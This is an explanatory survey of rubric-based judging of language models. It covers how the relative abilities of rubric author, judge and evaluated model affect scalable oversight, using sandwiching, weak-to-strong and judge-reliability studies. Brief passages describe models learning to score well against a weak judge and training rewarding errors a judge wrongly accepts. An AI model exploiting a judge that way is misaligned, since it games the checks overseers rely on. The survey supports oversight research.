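# Rubric author, judge and evaluated model: how their relative capabilities affect oversight

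## The three roles and the ways their capabilities can be ordered

Rubric-based judging means grading answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and AI developers now use the method to grade large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking.

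The scores measure how good a model is, and they are often used to train it as well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and each one receives a score. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, which means any flaw in the scoring also affects what the model learns.

The rubric author writes the criteria, the evaluated model produces an answer, and the judge decides which criteria the answer meets. Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish the same three roles in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, but call them the rubric generator, the policy (the usual word for a model in training) and the criterion evaluator. A person or an AI model can fill any of these roles, and one model can fill several at once.

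### An exam question and its score

Take a school physics question. A ball leaves the ground straight upwards at 20 metres per second. How high does it rise, if gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second? The answer is 20 metres. The evaluated model correctly equates the ball's energy of motion at the bottom with its energy of height at the top, then slips in the arithmetic and concludes "40 metres". The author's rubric and the judge's verdicts (1 for met, 0 for not met) might look like this:

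| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The final figure is 20 | 5 | 0 |
| The working uses conservation of energy or an equivalent equation of motion | 3 | 1 |
| The answer has the right unit | 1 | 1 |
| The answer mentions that it ignores air resistance | 1 | 0 |

The score is the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the total weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{5\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{5+3+1+1} = 0.4$$

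*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with yes-or-no verdicts. In some schemes, the judge instead returns a probability that each criterion is met, so a criterion given a 50% probability earns half its weight.

The figure 20 in the top row is an answer key, so a judge who knows no physics can compare 40 with 20. If the criterion had been "the final figure is correct", the judge would have had to solve the problem.

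A score can be wrong for two reasons. The judge may misread the answer and credit a criterion it does not meet (an application error), or the rubric may be a poor guide to good answers (a failure of rubric validity). For example, if the rubric author had made the arithmetic slip and written 40 into the key, even a perfectly careful judge would score the wrong answer above 0.9 and an otherwise identical answer ending in the correct "20 metres" at 0.4.

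### Thirteen orderings

If the author (A), judge (J) and evaluated model (M) all differ in ability, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank them. Ties add seven more: one in which all three are equal, three in which two share the top place, and three in which two share the bottom. The table groups these thirteen orderings by how A compares with M.

| Author against evaluated model | Possible orderings, strongest first |
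|---|---|
| Author stronger | J > A > M; J = A > M; A > J > M; A > J = M; A > M > J |
| Equal | J > A = M; J = A = M; A = M > J |
| Author weaker | J > M > A; J = M > A; M > J > A; M > J = A; M > A > J |

The comparison between author and evaluated model matters most because it affects what the rubric can contain. An author who could not have answered the question will often not know which points a good answer has to make, and a judge who sticks to the rubric won't add them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the rubric matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looked better because it was longer or sounded more confident. They then asked judges to pick the better answer, keeping the judging model and its settings fixed and changing only the rubric. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with rubrics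 written by human experts than with rubrics written by models, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap.

Ability may not explain all 27 points. Two annotators and a senior reviewer worked on each human rubric. Human preferences also determined which answer counted as better, so the human rubric writers probably had some advantage from sharing those tastes. The result still shows how much a score can change when the judge stays the same.

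The second axis is the judge's relative capability, which affects how much of what the author wrote reaches the score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific rubrics under five different judges, and the trained models' scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. A simple average of the judges did not beat the best single judge. But a better judge mainly removes errors in applying the rubric. The mistaken "40" in the key remains unless the judge is allowed to overrule the rubric.

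### Solving, specifying and checking

Calling one participant "stronger" than another means little unless the task is specified. An evaluated model may be better than the rubric author at recalling drug interactions but worse at judging whether a frightened patient will follow the advice, so the ordering can change from one question to the next, or between two criteria of the same rubric.

A model's capability also depends on its role, because solving a problem, stating what a good solution needs, and checking one stated requirement are different abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that current models check explicit criteria well but are much worse at working out which criteria matter. Rezaei and colleagues found a related gap between specifying what an answer needs and answering. When they gave four small models the rubric along with the question, the models' scores rose by 31 to 46 points,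 with one rising from 27 to 71 out of 100 on medical questions. Part of that rise must come from copying, since some criteria state facts that the answer needs. The rest suggests that the models could meet many requirements that they missed without the rubric.

Checking ability also varies with how a verdict is obtained. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on single criteria from science rubrics. When the model wrote out its verdicts, it scored 0.443 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o, a much larger judge, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the verdicts from the model's internal activity, agreement rose to 0.835. The classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, so some of its competence came from the larger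 judge.

A judge with neither an answer key nor a rubric may have to solve the task itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models such a judge as working out its own answer and comparing it with the one being graded. In this model, the judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, depends on its skill at the task. The orderings in the table rank the parties by ability on the task, but a party that ranks high can still be poor at its own role.

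### When a rubric adds oversight

Accurate scores do not by themselves show that the rubric did any work. That takes three comparisons.

In the comparison with the judge alone, the same judge grades the same answers without the rubric. A physics teacher would mark the ball question correctly with or without it, so for that judge the rubric adds consistency at most.

The rubric author can
 grade every answer directly instead of writing a rubric. This will usually be more accurate than any rubric, because the author can respond to answers they would not have anticipated when writing one. A rubric's advantage is that it spares the author this work. In the experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, ordinary rubric training on 12,519 medical questions took about a million calls to the judge, far more than a team of specialists could handle.

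A judge who accepts the author's word unchecked can be identified by what happens when the author is mistaken or dishonest. If the key wrongly gives 40, a judge who can do the sum may notice and object, but one who cannot will pass the error on. The scores are then only as reliable as the author, a situation called reduction to trust.

A rubric can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For example, a novice judge with an expert's answer key grades much better than a novice alone, but provides no check on the expert.

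For the first two comparisons there is a standard unit, the performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it for experiments in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a strong one:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result of the method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

The weak baseline is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 75%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the supervisor, and 1 means the method reaches the ceiling.

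A PGR score is specific to a dataset and pair of models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' best methods produced no gain beyond noise when the researchers moved it to a production-scale model. Calculating PGR also requires a known ceiling, so somebody must have the right answers.

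### Sandwiching

It is hard to study the supervision of models that surpass their supervisors, because researchers need right answers to check the results against. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a method called sandwiching to get around this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then try to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the stronger group must stay out of the training process entirely. Its judgments are used only afterwards, to check whether the weaker group succeeded.

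*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have achieved. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and repeat. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could do the final check on a model that surpasses all human experts.

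In their simpler first experiment, participants answered hard exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, with help from an unreliable chatbot. The researchers used existing answer labels in place of the experts. Assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one of them for doing too well without help.

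Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used rubrics in a sandwiching setup of this kind. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, stood in for the human expert and wrote the rubric. A weaker model was both the evaluated model and the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B at writing short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 at planning alignment research. Training directly on the expert's scores set the ceiling, which was 39 points above the model's score before training on the stories and 18 points above it on the plans.

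| Who supplies the training scores | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with the expert's general grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with the expert's rubric | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Expert grading directly | 100% | 100% |

For the stories, the rubric clearly added something the judge lacked, but it added nothing over the plain prompt for the research plans. In both settings it fell far short of the expert's direct grading, though it used 30 to 50 times fewer expert samples, and rewriting the rubric later in training brought little further gain.

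This design departs from Cotra's rule because the expert stand-in takes part in the training. It therefore measures how well a weaker judge can apply a strong author's judgment once it is written down, but does not show what the weaker party could do without a strong author. It also cannot test the comparison with unchecked trust, because the expert's scores define success and so the expert is never wrong within the experiment.

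### Who fills the roles in practice

Human experts write some rubrics, language models write others, and Chen and colleagues describe people and models writing them together. Judges tend to be cheaper than the best available models because they are used so often during training. Rezaei and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and kept the stronger GPT-5.4 for the final evaluation. They also found that a stronger training judge could improve the results. With Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter judge, a model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a conventional 8-billion-parameter judge, which needed more than ten times the judging time, the score reached 0.594.

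Most of these experiments evaluate small models, for which a stronger author is easy to find. No stronger model can write rubrics for the strongest model, but human experts still can on tasks where they outperform it. On the remaining tasks, the author can only be an equal, such as another copy of the same model, or a weaker model or person.

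## What the judge takes from the author and what it must supply itself

*Competence, Not Accuracy* models a judge that grades by solving the problem itself. This latent-solver model predicts how well such a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones, which gives a baseline for measuring what an author's rubric adds.

### A judge without an answer key

Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers and only one is right. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability $c$, the judge's competence. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the $k-1$ wrong answers. It approves the answer it is grading if that answer matches its own, and rejects it otherwise.

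Such a judge approves a right answer with probability $c$. It approves a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. With four possible answers ($k=4$) and a competence of $c=0.4$, it approves 40% of right answers and 0.6/3 = 20% of wrong ones.

These two rates determine the discrimination (AUC). Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. The judge approves the right one and rejects the wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. It gives both the same verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. In general, take the approval rate for right answers, subtract the rate for wrong ones, add 1 and halve the result. This gives:

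$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

The judge beats guessing only if $c > 1/k$, meaning it solves the question more often than random picking would. For free-text answers, $k$ is effectively infinite because two independent mistakes almost never produce the same wrong answer, so the AUC becomes $(1+c)/2$, or 0.70 for the same judge.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful, since models trained on similar data often fall for the same wrong answer. The paper therefore defines a collusion rate $\rho$, the probability that the judge's own answer matches the wrong answer it is grading. No deliberate cooperation is involved. With this rate, the formula becomes

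$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

For the judge in the example, $\rho$ is 0.2 if its mistakes are spread evenly. If $\rho$ rises to 0.4, the AUC falls to 0.5, even though the judge's competence is still well above 1/4. So $c > 1/k$ is necessary but not sufficient, and the first formula gives the best case.

### How real judges compare with the model

The researchers tested the formula on answers from Claude Haiku, with Claude Sonnet and Haiku itself as judges. To measure competence, they had each judge answer the questions and counted unfinished attempts as wrong.

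| Task | Possible answers | Judge | Competence | Highest AUC the formula allows | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | free text | Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions | free text | Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science | 4 | Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science | 4 | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

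On research mathematics, Sonnet solved few more questions than it would have by guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. Four of the five results stayed within the limit. The exception, Haiku on graduate science, may be due to differences in question difficulty. Answers to easy questions are more often right, so a judge that simply gave higher scores on easy questions would have an AUC above 0.5 without reading the answers. Comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question removes this effect, and it lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.86 to 0.74. The researchers could not make this correction for the science questions, which had one answer each. Haiku may also have solved some questions only after seeing someone else's working.

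Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. On mathematics they solved 8–21% of the questions, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions they solved 33–80%, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. These figures are not corrected for difficulty, which is why Qwen-7B had an AUC of 0.77 on the factual questions, when solving only 33% of them should have capped it at 0.67. On graduate science, two judges solved 37% and 42% of the four-option questions and still had AUCs just below 0.5. Judges that made the same mistakes as the evaluated model would produce this result.

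Published benchmark scores can overstate a judge's competence. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions when only finished attempts counted, and 63% when unfinished ones counted as wrong. It scored 55% on newer questions of similar difficulty, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

In a small trial with two or three runs per condition, the researchers also had the judge decide which changes to Haiku's written instructions to keep. On mathematics, Haiku ended with a score of 0.24 under the judge's decisions and 0.35 under random ones, so a judge below the threshold can do worse than random choice.

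### Giving the judge the author's key

The paper's model covers only judges with no rubric and no outside evidence. The following extension builds on the formula for illustration and is not one of the paper's results.

Give the judge an answer key that is right with probability $q$. If the judge compares answers with the key instead of with its own solution, $q$ takes the place of $c$. With four possible answers and a key that is right 90% of the time, the AUC is 0.93. Now suppose that the judge misapplies the key and records the opposite verdict a fraction $e$ of the time. This shrinks the distance from 0.5 by a factor of $1-2e$:

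$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\frac{qk-1}{2(k-1)}$$

| How often the key is right | No application errors | 5% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

When the author supplies an answer key, the judge only has to compare answers with it, so the judge's ability to solve the problem no longer appears in the formula. The judge with a competence of 0.4 had an AUC of 0.60 without a key. With a key that is right 90% of the time, its AUC rises to 0.89 if it gets 5% of comparisons wrong, and to 0.76 if it gets 20% wrong.

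The key helps only if it is right more often than the judge. A judge that could solve 95% of the questions would be less accurate if it followed a key that is right on 90%. The illustration also assumes that the key's errors are independent of the evaluated model's, which is unlikely if the author and the model are similar.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, ran an experiment close to this illustration. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a type of solar cell made from a family of crystals, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question, and only 20% of the answers were right. Three judges then graded the same answers with the key, with passages that the systems had retrieved from the literature, or with neither.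 The error rates they published imply these AUCs:

| Judge | With the key | With retrieved passages | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the key, two small judges improved from not much better than guessing to a higher AUC than a frontier model had without it. Qwen3-14B could grade answers from its own model well once it had the key. Without the key, both small judges gave the top rank to the worst of the six systems, which answered from memory and was right 4% of the time.

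Passages from the literature were a poor substitute for the key. Many questions asked for a figure such as the median efficiency across hundreds of papers, which cannot be calculated from eight passages. The key gave the judges the result of a long computation that they could not have repeated from the material they had.

The choice of judge still mattered when the judge had the answer key. Opus almost never misapplied the key, while Qwen3-8B approved 17% of wrong answers. The comparison was difficult partly because a figure might have to fall within 1% of the key, or a list of papers might have to match it exactly. Because most of the answers were wrong, these errors raised the accuracy measured by Qwen3-8B to 32.5%, when the true figure was 20.4%.

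### Changing the judge while the rubric stays the same

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that grading from a good rubric takes very little ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted 24 open-ended questions, with their official answers and marking criteria, from the published files of Taiwanese national examinations. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers.

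Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the judge explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers differently. Luna's score rose from 0.79 to 0.93 of full marks when it used more reasoning effort to answer, but extra effort by a judge changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Frontier-tier judges gave much the same scores.

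The 0.2% figure makes the judges look slightly more consistent than they are, because the variation between answers includes the difference between easy and hard questions. The change in a single answer's score is a more direct measure. When Lin replaced the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest, an answer's score changed by 0.019 of full marks on average, and by 0.167 at most.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions and measured how far the judges still agreed, using the intraclass correlation. This is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. If it were 1, the judges would be interchangeable.

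| What the judge had | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and mark levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria made no measurable difference once the judge had the official answer. Without the official answer, the judges became more generous by 0.074 of full marks, and their reasoning effort began to matter. The effect varied by question, as the latent-solver model would suggest. The judges' scores separated the answers as widely as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but only about a third as widely on questions where they needed the official answer.

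The experiment had no human graders, so it does not show whether the scores were right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that agreement cannot show this either, because measuring how often a judge is right requires verdicts already known to be correct. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, makes the related point that a poor rubric can cause the same grading error on every answer, which makes the grades consistent but wrong. Lin did check that blank papers always scored zero and that the official answers scored 0.99, but a judge can pass the second check by noticing that an answer repeats the key.

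Lin's cheapest judges were also fairly capable. With a key, the smaller models in the solar-cell experiment made many more mistakes than Opus, so a judge can be too weak for the job. Differences between judges may also matter more in training, as Liu and colleagues found, perhaps because training repeatedly rewards whatever a judge wrongly accepts.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it provides little evidence about whether an AI author could write a good answer key. Examining boards wrote the official answers, and the frontier model only had to find and copy them. The results therefore show how well a judge can use a good key. The boards publish no official answers for essays, however, and the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same marks at every level of guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

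### Changing the author while the judge stays the same

In the RubricBench experiments, Zhang and colleagues had seven judge models choose the better of two answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, and with a rubric written by people.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
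| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, and some judges did worse because the researchers had chosen misleading pairs. Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The human rubrics also removed most of the differences between judges, with six of the seven finishing within three points of each other. GPT-4o-mini gained as much as the others but finished about ten points below them, so a weak judge could use most, but not all, of what the human rubrics supplied.

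The rubrics differed mainly in what they required. Five automated methods for writing rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it rewarded an answer that had made up a rate of 3%. The human author contributed the requirement to ask for the rate, and any of these judges could presumably check whether an answer met it.

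The rubric writers had not seen the answers, so they could not tailor their criteria to them. Some of the gain may still come from preferences they shared with the people who judged which answers were better.

In RubricBench, even a rubric the judge wrote itself was better than none. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on RewardBench 2, another test of how well models pick the best answer. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% with its own. With rubrics from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 57.0%, no better than without a rubric.

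That average combines large gains and large losses. With the stronger model's rubrics, Qwen3-8B improved from 30% to 41% at checking precise instructions but fell from 70% to 53% on safety questions. When the researchers used a model to classify cases where Qwen3-8B had failed with its own rubrics, the most common problems were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24%).

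The two studies may disagree because they used different test questions. On RubricBench's misleading pairs, almost any list of requirements can help by drawing the judge's attention away from length and polish. On more ordinary questions, the judge's unaided impression is somewhat reliable, and a poor rubric can make its judgment worse.

Yue and colleagues got better results with a different kind of guidance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash studied 100 cases per subject with known correct choices, then wrote general instructions on what to check first and which rules apply when. These instructions raised Qwen3-8B to 70.5%. The small judge could evidently follow good guidance, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash had needed known answers to write it.

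### Where judges depart from the rubric

A judge can benefit from an author's knowledge only if it uses what the author wrote. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing the answer keys to factual questions with wrong ones and telling the judges to grade by the key. For example, if the false key named a different goalkeeper, the judge should have passed an answer naming that goalkeeper.

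GPT-4o graded 98.5% of science answers correctly with the original keys but only 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, which is about chance. Its most common mistake was to reject answers that matched the false key. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 60 points on the same questions, while GPT-5's never fell by more than 3 on any of the four question sets. Larger models were not consistently better at following the key, and stronger instructions only reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, though it helped when the false key was plausible.

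The judges graded almost perfectly when the swapped key matched the answer they would have given, so they understood the task. They also followed the key more closely on facts that change quickly, about which they had probably learned less in training. A judge's knowledge therefore interferes most with following the key when the judge already has a firm answer.

Ignoring the key can protect the judge from errors in it, but is a defect when the key is right. In the earlier illustration, suppose the judge with a competence of 0.4 ignores the key on a random fifth of the questions and uses its own answer. The answer it grades against is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time, and the AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.87. The AUC could rise instead if the judge overruled the key only when it had good reason to.

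When a task has no single right answer, its rubric leaves more room for the judge's own standards. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven models grade more than 1,300 university-level mathematical proofs that 48 experts had also graded. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for each problem, and the experts refined them. The expert rubric accepted any sound proof, while the course-specific rubric also penalised proofs that used advanced theorems a student would have had to derive first.

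The stricter rubric made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that agreed best with the experts. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. The researchers conclude that the judge largely applied its own standard for a correct proof. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experts graded only by the expert rubric. If few proofs broke the stricter rubric's additional rules, the scores of a judge that applied those rules would also have changed little.

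As a judge, GPT-5.2 Pro also approved 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick approved 75%. Together with the overall pass rates, these figures imply AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.61. Even with an expert-approved rubric, the judge has to follow the argument itself rather than simply compare the proof with the rubric, because a valid proof can take a route that nobody wrote down in advance.

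When assessing writing, the judge may fail to see the difference that a criterion describes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI writing with passages from research papers, published stories and high-quality Wikipedia articles. Rubrics that a model wrote in the usual way favoured the AI versions of paper sections every time. These rubrics were mostly lists of points to cover, so they rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper in one section. The researchers then had a model revise its method of writing rubrics until the human versions scored higher. The new rubrics put more weight on concision and on choosing what to leave out.

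They gave these improved rubrics to four judges of different strength. The three stronger ones preferred the human writing in all three fields. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest, agreed on research papers but scored the AI writing 0.55 points higher on stories and 0.39 points higher on Wikipedia articles. The researchers had developed the rubrics with a stronger judge, Muse Spark 1.1, so the wording may have suited stronger models. They also assumed that the published human writing was better. Even so, the same rubrics led to opposite conclusions on stories and Wikipedia articles depending on which judge applied them.

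A weak judge may also have limited how much a model improved in training. Li and colleagues trained a model to write stories and Wikipedia sections, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. On a scale where human writing scores 10, its stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2, but its Wikipedia sections improved only from 2.7 to 4.0. The researchers attribute the smaller gain partly to the judge.

### Criteria that a weak judge can apply

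The four criteria in the rubric for the physics question about the ball require different levels of ability from the judge. A judge who knows no physics can check whether the final figure is 20 and whether the answer mentions air resistance. To check for "the right unit", the judge has to know that height is measured in metres, unless the author writes "the unit is metres" instead.

The remaining criterion requires "conservation of energy or an equivalent equation of motion". A weak judge can look for the words "conservation of energy", but it needs to know physics to decide what counts as equivalent. For this part of the rubric, the judge is again in the position of the latent solver. For a yes-or-no question, $k$ is 2 and the formula reduces to AUC = $c$. A judge that recognises an equivalent method 60% of the time will have an AUC of 0.60 on that criterion, however good the rest of the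 rubric is.

If the author listed the acceptable methods, a weak judge would mark down a student who correctly found the height from the area under a speed–time graph, unless the list included that method. More specific criteria leave less for the judge to work out, but the author has to anticipate more of the acceptable answers. Such criteria work well for questions with one short answer and badly for proofs and stories, which can be good in too many ways to list.

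Judges also have trouble combining their verdicts. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that correctly noted an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another saw that both answers failed an essential requirement and picked the one that met more of the others. The rubric's author can take over this step by having the judge give only a verdict on each criterion and using a fixed formula to combine them. The judge then cannot let good style make up for failing an essential requirement, but the formula's weights have to be right because nothing else will correct them.

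Judges may also agree less when the evaluated model is better. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges applied the same 931 criteria to reports from three AI research tools. They agreed on 83% of verdicts for the weakest tool and 75% for the best. After correction for agreement by chance, they agreed least on optional criteria. A weak answer often omits something altogether, which is easy to see, but a strong answer may leave the judge to decide whether a point is explained well enough.

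A weak judge can therefore be trusted to apply criteria that name a fact or feature and require only a simple comparison, provided that the judge has no firm contrary answer of its own. Criteria such as "the proof is sound" or "the prose is economical" still need a judge that can recognise soundness or economy. A stronger author can break some of these into simpler checks, but only for the kinds of answer it can foresee.

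## When the author is stronger than the evaluated model

When the author outperforms the evaluated model and the judge does not, as in the orderings A > J = M and A > M > J, the author's own grades will be better than the judge's. A rubric then mainly saves the author time, but the grading loses whatever part of the author's judgment is not conveyed to the judge.

### What the rubric saves

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 answers to medical questions, and a doctor needs five minutes to grade each one. Grading them all would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. If the doctor instead spends one eight-hour day writing a rubric that covers all the questions, a cheap judge can do the grading.

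In general, let $g$ be the author's cost of grading one answer, $r$ the cost of writing the rubric and $j$ the judge's cost per answer. Grading $N$ answers directly costs $Ng$, while using the rubric costs $r + Nj$, so the rubric is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{r}{g-j}$$

If the judge costs almost nothing, the doctor's day of work pays for itself after 96 answers. A rubric written by an AI model saves less money because the judge still has to read every answer. If a judge call costs a tenth as much as an author call, the total cost can fall by at most 90%, however often the judge reuses the rubric.

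Writing rubrics also saves less of the author's time when each question needs its own. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of training on rubrics, used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. The evaluated model produced 16 answers to each question, so each rubric served 16 answers per pass through the questions. If writing a rubric took as long as grading four answers, the author would save three quarters of its time on the first pass and more on later ones. A single list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, would take even less time to write, but training with one produced a worse model. The researchers attribute this to the list missing what particular questions required.

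This all depends on a cheap judge that can apply the criteria. Xie and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model to write yes-or-no verdicts. On a controlled-format test, its weighted accuracy was 90%, slightly higher than that of an 8-billion-parameter model without that training.

### How much of an expert's judgment a rubric can carry

Ye and Benton's sandwiching experiments test this ordering. A frontier model serves as the expert, and the evaluated model judges its own work. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on 500 short topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for each of about 300 alignment research proposals.

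To write a rubric for the stories, the expert model studied ten answers along with its own critiques and the weak judge's. The researchers told it to look for systematic blind spots in the weak judge's grading. It wrote 20 candidate rubrics this way, and the researchers kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on 800 other answers. They trained on the average of those three scores, and after every 50 steps the expert graded 100 new answers. If quality had dropped, they stopped, collected new critiques and had the expert write new rubrics.

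The story run used about 3,000 expert gradings, mostly to choose between rubrics and check whether quality had dropped. Finding out whether a rubric still worked took more effort than writing one.

The unaided weak judge closed only 8% of the performance gap on stories and 39% on research plans, and even these figures are inflated because the researchers used expert gradings to pick each run's best point. Besides rubrics, they tried other ways of passing on the expert's judgment, including training the judge itself on the expert's critiques and scores (fine-tuning).

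| How the expert's judgment reached the judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, rewritten during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task, in the judge's instructions | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand gradings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
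| Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | not needed |

Rewriting the rubrics brought little improvement after the first round. By then, the evaluated model had learned to write stories that scored well, and the judge gave nearly all of them close to full marks even with a new rubric. The researchers also measured how well the judge and the expert agreed on which stories on the same topic were better. After 350 training steps, agreement was lower than at the start, and rubrics based on new critiques generally did not restore it. The researchers interpret this to mean that once a model has trained against a judge, changing the judge's instructions becomes less and less effective.

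Qwen3-8B could learn most of the expert's distinctions through fine-tuning, so the judge's weakness alone doesn't explain why a written rubric failed to convey them. Fine-tuning worked better partly because the judge learned from thousands of critiques, whereas each rubric drew on ten. An expert's judgment may also consist largely of knowing how general standards apply to particular cases, and a page of criteria can include only a few of those.

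The expert's critiques mattered more than its scores. Judges trained on the critiques alone did as well as judges trained on both. When the researchers trained a judge on scores alone, the stories began to get worse within 200 steps of every update.

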